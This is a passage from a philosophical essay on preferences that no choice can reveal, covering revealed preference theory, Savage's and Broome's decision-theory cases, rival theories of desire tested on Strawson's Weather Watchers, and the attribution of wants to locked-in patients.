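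An economist who calls (a, a) the better equilibrium is therefore relying on a preference that neither player's actions reveal. The problem extends beyond the beach example, because economists routinely judge outcomes by Pareto efficiency, meaning whether a change could make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Rubinstein and Salant consider the reply that an inefficient outcome is unstable because everyone would support moving to a better one. They answer that such a move usually involves other people acting differently, so a person's preference for it may not be observable in any choice she faces.

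An experimenter could reveal the preference by changing the game. If she told Ines to pick a meeting place for both players, Ines would have to choose between (a, a) and (b, b). The preference is therefore hidden only if we consider just the choices the players actually have. Whether economists may also count choices that nobody has been offered is part of a longer dispute about what preferences are.

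### Would-be choices

Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends the view that a preference is a state of mind that ranks things by everything that matters to the agent's choice, apart from her beliefs and constraints. Beliefs and preferences together lead to choices, so neither can be inferred from choices alone. Hausman borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala in which Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, but Tony prefers Vesuvio and wrongly thinks it is closed.

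Hausman also argues that economists could not do their work if preferences were only choices. Game theorists have to assign a player utilities for outcomes that only another player can bring about. Anyone predicting how a citizen will vote needs to know which candidate he wants to win, though no single voter chooses the winner. His past votes help to predict his vote between two new candidates only to the extent that they are evidence of what he thinks of the new candidates' policies and personalities. And if "she preferred teaching" meant only that she chose teaching, it could not explain her choice.

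Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of the objection about beliefs. Economists have to consider what is in an agent's mind, but only to decide which options to model her as choosing between. Pizza Vesuvio isn't one of Tony's options, because he doesn't think he can eat there, so his choice of Bella Napoli doesn't count against his preferring Vesuvio. Preferences can still be patterns of choice. Hausman replies that on this account Vincent and Tony make different choices when they walk through the same door, and an observer couldn't see the difference. To find out what Tony believes, an economist would have to assume something about what he wants. Hausman allows that Thoma could answer that economists can let others explain how we attribute beliefs.

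According to Thoma, as Hausman quotes her, economists who say that someone prefers a to b mean only that the person does or would choose a over b from some specified set. If we consider only actual choices, this gives strange results for an option that is never available. Suppose that preferring surgery to teaching means never choosing teaching when surgery is also available. The would-be surgeon meets this condition because surgery is never available to her. But she also never chooses surgery when teaching is available, so she prefers teaching to surgery as well. If we instead require that she has chosen surgery over teaching, she has no preference for surgery, however much she longs for it. Hausman makes a similar objection using a choice he has never faced, between bran flakes and toast with marmalade.

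The obvious remedy is to include hypothetical choices, so that she prefers surgery if she would choose it were it open to her. Hausman objects that a hypothetical choice is only a prediction of a choice. Anyone who makes this prediction attributes to her now a disposition to take the surgical post if she believed she could have it. Since this disposition depends on a belief, he counts it as a mental preference under another name.

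A behaviourist might answer that many respectable sciences study dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops. But what the woman would do is not part of her behaviour, just as the glass's fragility is not something it has done. Two women could have done exactly the same things all their lives and still differ in what they would do if a hospital rang tomorrow. Hausman's position is therefore stronger, at least against anyone who hoped to define preferences by observable behaviour. He grants that some dispositions are not mental, and agrees with Guala that committees, other animals and robots may have preferences with a different basis from ours.

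Adaptive preferences raise a further problem for hypothetical choice. If making surgery available again would revive the woman's wish for it, her choice in that situation would differ from what she prefers now, while it is unavailable.

Other defences of revealed preference rest on what economic models are for. Thoma thinks that identifying preferences with choices lets economists leave aside what goes on in people's heads. Hausman thinks his own notion of preference already leaves out most of the psychology. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, takes up two objections, that revealed-preference explanations are circular and that they don't give causes. She thinks both assume an account of explanation that a revealed-preference theorist should reject in favour of explanation as unification, which means accounting for many different facts in the same way.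 This may be a good defence of how economists model shoppers, but it helps less here, because there are no choices between surgery and teaching to unify. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, is surprised that the theory has lasted so long despite the objections to it.

### Impossible acts in decision theory

We can at least describe the offer that would show where the woman ranks surgery. Standard decision theory also uses preferences that could be shown only by an offer nobody could make.

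The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). An act, in his sense, assigns a consequence to every state of the world. If I take an umbrella, I stay dry in the state where it rains and carry it needlessly in the state where it doesn't. Savage's agent ranks every act that anyone could construct on paper by pairing states with consequences. These include the constant acts, each of which has the same consequence in every state. By ranking the constant acts, she ranks the consequences themselves.

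Many constant acts are impossible. If one of the consequences is "getting soaked in a downpour", the corresponding constant act soaks the agent in a downpour even in the state where no rain falls. Nobody can perform this act or offer it to anyone.

Savage needed to separate what an agent believes from what she wants. Suppose she would rather have a ticket that pays $100 if it rains than one that pays $100 if it stays dry. We can conclude that she thinks rain is more likely only if $100 is worth as much to her when it rains as when it stays dry. Savage's theory therefore requires a consequence to have the same value in every state in which it occurs.

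In a letter to Savage in 1971, the economist Robert Aumann objected that this often fails. He described a man who loves his wife and learns that she needs an operation which she has an even chance of surviving. The man can bet $100 on her survival or on the toss of a fair coin. Suppose that winning the money is worth 10 to him if she lives and nothing if she dies. The two bets are then worth

½ × 10 = 5 (on her survival) and ½ × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 2.5 (on the coin).

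A man thinks his wife is as likely to live as to die, and he bets that she will live. An observer who assumed that the money was worth the same to him either way would wrongly conclude that he thought she was more likely to live than die.

We could try to repair the theory by describing the consequences more fully, as "$100 with my wife alive" and "$100 without her". But the constant act for the first consequence gives him the money and his living wife even in the state where the operation kills her. In his reply, Savage took the difficulty seriously but was willing to accept such acts. He said he could contemplate the lady's dying, medically speaking, and yet being restored to her husband in good health, and that he wouldn't mind being hanged if it did no harm to his health or reputation. He knew this might sound grotesque but thought it a useful way to bring the danger of being hanged within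 the theory.

A preference between two such acts is hypothetical in a much stronger sense than the woman's preference for surgery. An experimenter could elicit it by an offer only if they could raise the dead. Savage could ask the husband to imagine the act and say how he ranks it, but the answer would be testimony rather than a choice.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), did without constant acts by having the agent rank propositions. She can rank "it rains tomorrow" against "it stays dry" in the same list as "I take an umbrella", although only the last is up to her. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives the formula. If a proposition p can come true in several mutually exclusive ways, p₁, p₂ and so on, its desirability is

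Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p),

where P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ given that p is true.

For example, suppose the woman thinks that if she did become a surgeon, there would be a two-thirds chance of a post in her home town, which she values at 120, and a one-third chance of one far away, which she values at 60. "I become a surgeon" then has a desirability of

⅔ × 120 + ⅓ × 60 = 100.

Her chance of becoming a surgeon doesn't appear in the calculation, so the 100 stays the same whether that chance is one in two or one in a million. But the chance has to be more than zero if we define conditional probability in the usual way, as P(pᵢ and p) divided by P(p), so the formula gives no answer for a woman who is certain that she will never be a surgeon.

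### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome found preferences of this kind in a much more ordinary setting, a man deciding what to do with his holiday. Given the choice between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays at home. He would go to Rome rather than go mountaineering. But offered mountaineering or staying at home, he goes mountaineering. His choices go round in a circle,

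home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home,

and so appear to violate transitivity, which most decision theorists regard as a basic requirement of rationality.

Maurice has an explanation. If he turned down mountaineering to stay at home, he would look like a coward, whereas no courage is needed to visit Rome. So "staying at home" covers two outcomes. Call them home-over-Rome, where he stays in after refusing Rome, and home-over-mountains, where he stays in after refusing the climb. His ranking can then be

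home-over-Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home-over-mountains.

The circle has disappeared, and the ranking still predicts all three choices.

It also contains preferences that he apparently can't show. He ranks home-over-Rome above home-over-mountains, but nobody can offer him a choice between the two, because each is defined by what else was on offer. Nor can anyone straightforwardly offer him a choice between home-over-Rome and mountaineering, because once mountaineering is on offer, staying at home means refusing it. Broome calls such preferences nonpractical.

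If we can always describe outcomes more finely, we can defend anyone's choices in the same way. A person who chooses once from each pair of three options can follow eight patterns of choice, two of which are cyclic. If we describe each option together with the one it was up against, we get six outcomes, each of which occurs in only one of the three choices. We can then rank the three outcomes he took above the three he refused, and this transitive ranking fits his choices whichever pattern they followed. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem, because transitivity no longer excludes any pattern of choice. Six outcomes make 15 pairs, and in 12 of them the preference is nonpractical.

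In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses the problem against followers of David Hume, who thought it "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Broome divides Humeans into extreme and moderate. Extreme Humeans hold that no preferences are irrational. Moderate Humeans agree that no single preference is irrational, but think that some sets of preferences are, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Most people who take decision theory as a guide to rational choice and leave the agent's ends up to her are moderates.

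Broome thinks we need a rule about when a difference between outcomes counts, or transitivity becomes empty. One version lets us treat home-over-Rome and home-over-mountains as different outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Another version always lets us distinguish them, but requires Maurice to be indifferent between them unless some difference justifies a preference. If fear of looking cowardly doesn't justify one, Maurice is irrational under both versions. But a Humean can't accept either, because each implies that a preference can be irrational on its own. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean must let people choose in any pattern, and so must either become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

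James Dreier, whose reply Mamou discusses, tries to defend the moderate by looking at what Maurice cares about. Maurice's choices are rational if he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because of how staying at home would compare with the particular thing he had turned down. They are irrational if he hadn't noticed the circle, or noticed it but doesn't care about any such difference. In terms of the ranking, the test is whether he would prefer home-over-Rome to mountaineering. Transitivity then constrains his preferences again, and the standard comes from his own concerns, not from a rule about which concerns are reasonable. But whether he is rational now depends on a preference he may never be able to act on.

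Mamou argues that this test can fail a rational person. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing, so she chooses the mountains over home, and she likes Rome even better than the mountains. But if she goes to Rome knowing that she could have stayed at home, she feels homesick. She therefore distinguishes two kinds of trip to Rome, but she doesn't distinguish two ways of staying at home, and she would rather ski than stay at home whatever the other options were. She fails the test, though her choices make as much sense as his. A third traveller, Alanis, reasons as Mauricette does but also happens to prefer staying at home, when Rome was the alternative, to mountaineering. She passes the test, although that preference doesn't explain her circular choices.

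These cases count against the specific test more than against the idea behind it. Dreier could ask Mauricette whether she cares about any difference between the outcomes, and she would tell him about Rome. Mamou foresees this reply and objects that an agent would then have to check all her preferences of this kind before she could claim to be rational. That would take a lot of checking, because ten options offered in pairs give 90 finely described outcomes and 4,005 pairs of outcomes, of which she could face only 45. But she could wait until someone pointed out a circle in her preferences and then consider just the outcomes in it.

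Mamou's own answer is that Broome asks too much of decision theory. Anyone who applies the theory starts from a description of the options and assumes that it includes everything the agent cares about. In a textbook problem about betting on the colour of a ball, the reader assumes that the gambler cares about the money and not about whether red is pretty. Maurice is irrational if "home, Rome, mountaineering" is a complete description of what matters to him, but consistent if the finer description is the complete one. He can't claim that both are complete. A moderate Humean can therefore keep transitivity and leave the question of how to describe a choice correctly to a separate theory, which nobody has yet worked out.

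It makes no difference, Mamou adds, if we use Jeffrey's theory. Suppose Maurice values staying at home at 90 if he doesn't look like a coward and at 10 if he does, with Rome at 70 and mountaineering at 50. If he thinks the two cases equally likely, "I stay at home" has a desirability of

½ × 90 + ½ × 10 = 50,

the same as mountaineering. But he can reply that in each of his choices he knew which kind of staying at home was on offer, so the average never came into it.

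Mamou is right that the axioms don't supply a description. But this postpones Broome's question more than it answers it. Mamou partly concedes this by leaving open whether an anti-Humean argument might succeed at the earlier stage. Nobody can find Maurice irrational until somebody says which description is right. To know whether the finer description is right for him, we have to know whether he really minds looking like a coward, which brings back the preferences he can't show.

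He might be able to show one of them after all. Suppose two friends have left him messages, one about Rome and the other about the mountains, and he has time to return only one call. If he rings the first friend, he will turn down Rome and stay at home. If he rings the second, he will go mountaineering. He is therefore choosing between staying at home after turning down Rome and going mountaineering. He ranks the first option higher, so he should ring the first friend. Mauricette, who would rather ski than stay at home, should ring the second, so we could tell the two apart by whom they ring.

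Maurice could object that dodging the mountaineer's call is cowardly. In that case, staying at home after dodging it isn't the outcome he had in mind, and his choice of whom to ring doesn't reveal how he ranks the outcome he did have in mind. If he insists that he means staying at home without ever having had the chance to go mountaineering, nobody could offer him a choice between that and mountaineering, because the offer would give him the chance.

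## Is wanting something just being disposed to act to get it?

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separates wish from choice, which allows for wants that no choice could reveal. People can wish for the impossible, such as never dying, and for things their own efforts couldn't bring about, such as a particular athlete's victory. Nobody chooses these things, because we choose only what we think is in our power. We also wish mainly for ends, such as health, and choose the means we think will achieve them.

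In these terms, the would-be surgeon wishes to be a surgeon and chooses to teach. Her wish might be an ordinary want that she can't act on, or it might be a different kind of state. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished wishing from wanting and wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". She set aside idle wishes, which people express in sentences like "if only Troy had not fallen". The chief mark of an idle wish is that the person does nothing towards fulfilling it, whether or not she could. This groups a woman who can't train as a surgeon with one who could but doesn't try. Later philosophers have tried to keep Anscombe's link between wanting and action without requiring that a person who wants something act to get it.

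### The action-based theory

The most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), identifies desires with dispositions to act. Janet craves a mango, but there are none in the house and she can't face going to the shop. She isn't trying to get a mango, though she would if it were less trouble. The simplest version of the theory is therefore:

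to desire p is to be disposed to act so as to bring about p,

where p is a state of affairs, such as Janet's eating a mango. This includes too much, since a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. A better version brings in beliefs:

to desire p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring about p.

Robert Stalnaker proposed in *Inquiry* (1984) that to want p is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring p about if one's beliefs, whatever they are, were true. Suppose a man walks to a café, unaware that it has closed down. His walk would get him coffee if the café were open, as he believes, so we can say that he wants coffee. Stalnaker similarly defined belief as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true.

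Dennis Stampe described a case that is still a problem for the view that wanting something is just being disposed to act to get it. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and his nerves then dispose him to serve in that way. Both versions of the view that mention beliefs imply that he wants to double-fault.

The would-be surgeon raises a different difficulty. She believes that her tremor rules out surgery. If all her present beliefs were true, nothing she did would make her a surgeon, so given those beliefs she isn't disposed to do anything that would make her one. But if she came to believe that some act would work, she would presumably do it. On the action-based theory, then, she wants to be a surgeon only if the relevant dispositions include what she would do if she had beliefs she doesn't now hold.

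Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker make this explicit in their chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017). Their condition is:

if a person desires p, then for any type of act φ, she is disposed to do φ in circumstances where she takes doing φ to be conducive to p.

An act here can be spoken or mental, such as deliberately picturing a scene. Döring and Eker think that everyone who desires something meets this condition, but they don't offer it as a complete definition, because a desire may involve other dispositions. They also have in mind standing desires, which a person keeps while thinking about other things. Someone who wants to live a long and healthy life still wants it when he falls asleep in front of the television.

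### Wants that no action can serve

Timothy Schroeder imagines an ancient Greek mathematician who badly wants π to be irrational but knows he can do nothing about it. Döring and Eker, who call him Pythagoras, reply that their condition concerns what he would do if he came to think that some act would help. He would be mistaken, but he would presumably act on the thought.

They treat wants about the past the same way. John longs to experience the Belle Époque at first hand and has no interest in the early Middle Ages. If he could travel back to either period, and believed that he could, he would choose the Belle Époque. This is already true of him, even if nobody can travel back in time.

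Another of Schroeder's examples is a person who wants a committee to decide in his favour without his doing anything to influence it. Trying to get this outcome seems to defeat the purpose, but Döring and Eker point out that he can still refrain from lobbying and, if he hears that a well-connected uncle is about to telephone the members, ask the uncle not to.

Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, argues that replies of this kind stretch the idea of a disposition too far. He looks for a desire that comes with no disposition to act at all, even in ways that wouldn't help. A bereaved person's desire to have the dead person back doesn't qualify, because grief still makes people do things, however futile. Milligan calls a desire helpless if we can do nothing to fulfil it. A helpless desire is also whimsical if the person sees the thing as neither valuable for its own sake nor part of what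 makes a life go well. One example is wanting the sun to shine on some remote future date.

To show that such a whim can be a real desire, Milligan describes two close friends, X and Y. X has just written a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is H₂O. Y wants the paper to succeed because it is right, as well as for the sake of X's reputation. So once Y understands the argument, he wants Torter to be H₂O. He has no interest in the chemistry of distant planets and won't gaze at the night sky in frustration. But he cares about his friend, and this gives his desire what Milligan calls a "borrowed seriousness".

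A defender of the action-based theory will say that Y is disposed to act, since he would do something if he thought it would help. Milligan replies by limiting the conditions that can trigger a disposition. One limit, which he takes from Galen Strawson, is that the conditions can't include turning the thing in question into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the chemicals that make up Milligan's body would count as disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, because it would applaud if somebody first arranged it into Milligan.

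Milligan adds that the conditions can't include a change in the agent's beliefs about which outcomes are desirable or which acts would bring them about. Otherwise, Gandhi would have been disposed to commit mass murder, because he would have tried it if he had thought it desirable and seen his chance. On Milligan's view, someone who would act if she came to believe that acting would help has only a disposition to acquire a disposition. He reports that Smith's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998) treats this distinction as a quibble. Milligan answers that it matters in ethics, because we blame people for a disposition to murder, whereas people who could merely come to acquire one are at worst morally weak.

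The Gandhi example supports Milligan's rule for new beliefs about what is desirable, but not for new beliefs about means. If Gandhi came to think murder desirable, he would have a new want, and we could learn nothing about his old ones from what he did next. But suppose the would-be surgeon hasn't heard that doctors can now cure her kind of tremor, and would book the treatment on the day she read about it. On Milligan's rule, she isn't yet disposed to book it. Yet reading about it wouldn't change her character or what she cares about, and it seems natural to say that she was ready to take such a chance all along. The action-based theory was also meant to allow for different acts as beliefs about means change. Milligan's rule holds those beliefs fixed, so it excludes the theory without showing what is wrong with it.

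Y is still an awkward case. If he came to believe that pressing a button would turn Torter into H₂O, he might well leave it alone, because he wants his friend to have discovered a truth and doesn't want to manufacture one for him. It is hard even to imagine what he would do to make the paper have been right all along.

### The Weather Watchers

Strawson's own example, from *Mental Reality* (1994), describes creatures that can't act at all. The Weather Watchers are intelligent and live rooted to the surface of their planet. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions and beliefs, and are deeply interested in the local weather. But they lack the physiology for any kind of behaviour, and they can't perform mental acts either. Thoughts and images come to them, but they can't call any up. They don't imagine that they can change the weather, and Strawson stipulates that they "are not even disposed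 to behave in any way". He thinks a Weather Watcher could still want the sun to come out. If so, wanting can't consist in a disposition to act.

Weather Watchers are worse off than a person with paralysis, because they have never tried to do anything, while a paralysed person can still try to move. Milligan accepts that a paralysed person keeps their dispositions and thinks this is part of what makes paralysis frustrating.

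Some philosophers would deny that Strawson has described a possible creature. Donald Davidson and other interpretationists hold that an organism has desires because attributing them makes sense of its behaviour. A Weather Watcher has no behaviour, so on this view nothing would make it true that it wanted sun rather than rain. Strawson can answer that he has given the creatures feelings as well. One that is delighted by sun and miserable in rain differs from one that feels the opposite, even if no observer could tell which was which. This may not persuade interpretationists, but anyone who doesn't already share their theory has little reason to find the Weather Watchers inconceivable.

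Döring and Eker accept that the creatures are conceivable and argue that they do have dispositions to act, which their incapacity prevents from ever showing. They introduce Wendy, a Weather Watcher who strongly favours a snow shower and dislikes the idea of rain. Compare two claims about her:

1. If Wendy thought that imagining a snow shower would help to bring one about, and could make herself imagine things, she would imagine a snow shower.
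2. If Wendy thought that imagining a rain shower would help to bring one about, and could make herself imagine things, she would imagine a rain shower.

Given what Wendy likes, (1) seems true and (2) seems false. On Döring and Eker's view, this is because she is inclined to act to get snow but not to get rain.

If it is strictly impossible for Wendy to act, the standard account of such conditionals, which Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, makes (1) and (2) both true, and the contrast between snow and rain disappears. On that account, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the conditional is true whatever B is. Döring and Eker reject the standard account for impossible conditions, as do logicians who extend it by adding impossible worlds. Döring and Eker also mention a less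 drastic solution. It may not be strictly impossible for Wendy to act, since a drug might conceivably enable creatures like her to perform mental acts. In that case the standard account gives the right answers.

Strawson could object that giving Wendy the power to act turns her into an agent, which his limit on triggering conditions forbids. But Wendy's present liking for snow determines what she would do if she could act, whereas nothing about the heap of chemicals determines whether it would applaud or boo once someone had made it into a person.

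This seems a good answer to Strawson, but it raises a problem for anyone who thinks that wanting is nothing more than a disposition to act. We accept (1) and reject (2) because we already know that Wendy favours snow. Her attitude seems to explain her disposition, and it could hardly do so if the two were the same thing. Döring and Eker hold the weaker view that a standing desire is a set of dispositions, of which the disposition to act is a necessary part but not the whole.

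### Wishes and attainable outcomes

Despite defending Wendy's dispositions, Döring and Eker deny that she desires snow. They think she only wishes for it, because desire has to meet a further condition:

if a person desires p, there is at least one type of act that she does not regard as useless for bringing about p.

A person who desires something needn't have any particular act in mind, as long as she hasn't ruled them all out. Pythagoras and the Weather Watchers have ruled them all out, so on this view they have wishes rather than desires. A wish includes the same inclination to act as a desire and lacks only the thought that acting might help.

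English grammar gives some support to the view that wanting something is just being disposed to act to get it. "I wish that I had been there" is a normal sentence, but "I want that I had been there" isn't. However, Döring and Eker grant that a mourner who cries "I want him back!" speaks perfectly naturally.

Döring and Eker present their condition as a cautious form of an idea they find in J. David Velleman. In *The Guise of the Good* (1992), Velleman argued that desire aims at the attainable, much as belief aims at the truth, and rejected the old view that desire aims at the good. They quote him as using "attainable" to mean "a possible future outcome".

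Taken literally, Velleman's phrase and Döring and Eker's condition give different results. Sunshine tomorrow is a possible future outcome, so a Weather Watcher could desire it in Velleman's sense, though not in theirs. If the would-be surgeon's tremor is incurable, surgery isn't part of any future open to her, so she couldn't desire it in Velleman's sense. But she meets Döring and Eker's condition, because she knows that completing surgical training is the type of act that makes people surgeons.

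It isn't clear that their condition can include the woman while excluding Wendy. They say it excludes only people who think that nothing they could do in any possible situation would help. The woman can think of a situation in which her hands are steady, but Wendy could just as well think of one in which she has limbs and a snow machine.

The distinction between wishing and wanting also depends on whether a person thinks she might be able to bring the thing about, rather than on how much she cares. Suppose Wendy begins to wonder whether imagining snow might bring it on after all. Her wish becomes a desire, although she favours snow as much as before. Likewise, if a woman has given up all hope of surgery, calling her attitude a wish rather than a want doesn't tell us whether she ranks surgery above teaching.

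### Theories that start from something else

Strawson thinks that the Weather Watchers have wants because they have feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the pleasure-based theory like this:

to desire p is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that p, and displeasure in its seeming that not-p.

The word "seeming" allows for mistakes, since a Weather Watcher who dreams of sunshine can enjoy the sunshine even if it is raining. Strawson also holds that a state can be about something only if it is connected to consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely tied to desire.

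One objection is that people want things that give them no pleasure. Someone may strongly want to attend a close relative's funeral without being disposed to enjoy it. Döring and Eker suggest that relief would be a more plausible candidate than pleasure, but don't pursue the idea.

Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees with Strawson that wanting isn't a disposition to act, but thinks it isn't essentially a matter of feeling either. We want most things for the sake of other things, and expecting pleasure from an end doesn't make us expect it from the means. Jock, for example, wants to go jogging before breakfast because he wants to be healthy, but he may never come to enjoy jogging. People also want their children to flourish after they themselves are dead, when they won't feel anything.

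Being disposed to take pleasure in something is also not enough for wanting it. A person may be disposed to enjoy a food she has never heard of, but it would be odd to say that she already wants it. Roughley adds that if wants were dispositions to feel pleasure, we would have to discover them by watching how we react. We usually know what we want without making that inference.

Roughley then extends Strawson's thought experiment by imagining that the Weather Watchers also lose the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. These Disaffected Weather Watchers still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them. Roughley thinks they retain the core of wanting, which he describes, following Anthony Kenny, as the attitude a person expresses by saying "Let it be the case that p". Action and pleasure are typical effects of this attitude in human beings, but neither is essential to it.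 A creature does need beliefs to have this attitude, because it must understand what it would be for something to be the case.

Roughley is persuasive about Jock but less convincing about the Disaffected Weather Watchers. It is hard to see how setting a standard for the weather differs from sorting days into two groups. A judge at a dog show can note which poodles meet the standard without wanting any of them to. Roughley's example of a want without feeling is a cleaner who, asked what she wants, says "To empty your rubbish bin". She needn't look forward to it, but she is about to do it. She and Jock, who goes jogging, have the motivation, and parents who care about what happens after their deaths have the feeling, but the Disaffected Weather Watchers have neither. Roughley concedes that we might not call what remains "wanting" in the everyday sense.

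Schroeder looks for the nature of desire in the brain. Action, pleasure and some kinds of attention have a common cause, he argues, in the reward system, which releases the chemical dopamine and drives a form of unconscious learning. An animal expects a certain reward, compares it with what it gets, and adjusts its habits to fit. On this reward-based theory,

to desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning.

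Weather Watchers could therefore want sunshine without being able to move or feel, if sunshine changed their mental habits in the right way. For example, one that happened to be thinking about the sea when the sun came out might think about the sea more often afterwards.

Carolyn Morillo also starts from the brain's reward system, but she identifies its activity with episodes of pleasure, and those episodes with desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence against this view, namely that rats deprived of their reward systems can still enjoy tastes and that some drugs cause pleasure without working through the system. This evidence favours Schroeder's view that the system is one cause of pleasure, not pleasure itself. But on his theory, a creature could want sunny days without liking them, minding their absence or being moved to do anything about them, and many people would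 hesitate to call that a want.

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau stay closer to the action-based theory. On their function-based view, a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, roughly as a heart's function is to pump blood. A heart that can't pump still has that function, and similarly a person can have a desire that never leads to action. The view also handles the case of the tennis player, because his belief about the serve doesn't have the function of making him double-fault.

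If a biological function comes from evolutionary history, whether the Weather Watchers have desires depends on their ancestors. If those ancestors walked around looking for sunshine, the state that once moved them might still have the function of producing movement. If none of their ancestors ever acted, none of their states can have evolved to produce action, so they have no desires, whatever they feel about the weather. Oddly, this means that two Weather Watchers could have identical inner lives even though only the one whose ancestors walked would want anything.

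Hunter, in *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, drops the assumption that wanting is a state of mind at all. Hunter's definition is:

X wants Y if and only if X needs Y and lacks Y.

What a thing needs depends on what it takes to be a good thing of its kind. A gear needs oil to run well and a geranium needs water to be healthy, so a dry gear wants oil and a dry geranium wants water. This old use of "want" survives in sentences such as "the wheel wants greasing". Neither lacking nor needing is a disposition, so on this account no want is a disposition to act, and a gear can want oil even though it can't oil itself.

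Unlike gears, people can know what they want and can partly determine what they want by deciding how to live. They can also be mistaken about it. Sarah may be short of protein without knowing that she wants it. Roberta only thinks she wants arsenic, because she wrongly believes she needs it in her diet. Hunter therefore suggests revising Anscombe's remark to say that trying to get a thing is the primitive sign of knowing that one wants it.

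On this account, the Weather Watchers want sunshine if they need it to be healthy and aren't getting enough, regardless of their interest in the weather. If they long for snow but don't need it, they are mistaken about what they want.

Hunter answers the objection that people want ice cream without needing it by saying that everybody needs a little joy at times. That answer is harder to extend to the would-be surgeon. If she would live just as well as a teacher, the account implies that she doesn't want to be a surgeon, even if she has ranked it first for twenty years. Hunter allows that "want" may have more than one meaning and distinguishes wanting from preferring. The account may well be right about the wheel and the geranium, but it doesn't explain what it is to rank an outcome above the ones we can have.

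### What each theory would accept as evidence

Because the theories locate wanting in different places, they also differ over how we could find out that somebody wants something.

| View | Do the Weather Watchers want sunshine? | Evidence of a want |
|---|---|---|
| Action-based | Only if dispositions they can never use count | What the agent does, or would do, when she thinks an act will help |
| Döring and Eker's | No, they wish for it | The same, together with signs that she hasn't ruled out every act |
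| Pleasure-based | Yes, if its seeming sunny would please them and its seeming not to be would displease them | How she feels when she seems to have the thing or to lack it |
| Reward-based | Yes, if it drives their learning in the right way | What she learns from outcomes, and activity in the reward system |
| Function-based | It depends on what their states evolved to do | What a state of that kind is for, even if it can't do its job |
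| Roughley's | Yes, even if they feel nothing | Typical effects of wanting, none of them essential |
| Hunter's | Yes, if they need it and lack it | What she needs and what she already has |

Roughley lists the effects of wanting something. A person who wants p may act to bring it about, try to find out whether it has happened, or talk about it. She notices information that bears on it and daydreams about it, and she may feel pleasure or pain about it. Suppose the would-be surgeon reads about new operations, brings them up at dinner and spots every hospital advertisement in the newspaper. For Roughley, these are all symptoms of wanting to be a surgeon. Reading about operations isn't a way of becoming a surgeon, so on the action-based theory it is only a clue to what she would do if she saw a way to become one. A pleasure-based theorist would be more interested in how she felt when she dreamed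 of operating. On Hunter's account, none of this settles whether she wants to be a surgeon, though it may show that she thinks she does.

If she is unhappy that she isn't a surgeon, her unhappiness might be a cause of her want or a result of it. Roughley suggests asking whether it would go away if the want did. Water relieves a dry throat, for example, but losing the wish to drink would not. If ceasing to care about surgery would end her unhappiness just as well as becoming a surgeon, then the unhappiness comes from wanting something she doesn't have, and is good evidence that she wants it.

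Maria Alvarez, in another chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, argues that a desire has to show itself in action, speech or private thoughts and feelings, whereas a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. We wouldn't say that a man wanted a holiday if he never thought about holidays, considered taking one or expected to enjoy one. If the teacher hadn't thought about surgery in ten years, Alvarez would deny that the teacher had wanted it during that time, even if she would have accepted a hospital's offer immediately.

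## How are wants attributed to people who cannot move or speak?

Illness or injury can leave a person able to think but almost unable to move or speak. Unlike the Weather Watchers, she has acted and spoken before, so people who know her usually have some idea of what she used to want. How much they can learn about what she wants now depends on which responses she can still make.

A person with locked-in syndrome, usually the result of a stroke in the brainstem, is fully conscious but can't speak or move her arms and legs. She can typically still blink or move her eyes up and down, and can use a letter code to tell people what she wants, though slowly. Other patients show no visible response at the bedside, but recordings of their brain activity show that they are following instructions. Researchers had used 25 different labels for this condition before Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (2025)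 polled 96 specialists for *Consensus on covert awareness*, and the specialists came to favour "covert awareness". These patients can at best answer yes or no, with the help of a machine. In others, no test finds any awareness, and the only evidence about their wants is what they said and did before.

The boundaries between these conditions depend partly on the tests. *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (du Bois, Korik and colleagues, 2026) explains that a person with complete locked-in syndrome is conscious but has lost even her eye movements, so at the bedside she appears unaware of anything. Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and assume that an unconscious person is conscious. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* (2025) describes two people in the last stage of the motor neurone disease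 ALS, which doctors commonly regard as complete locked-in syndrome. Every measure suggested that they had lost consciousness, although nobody could prove it.

### People who can still signal

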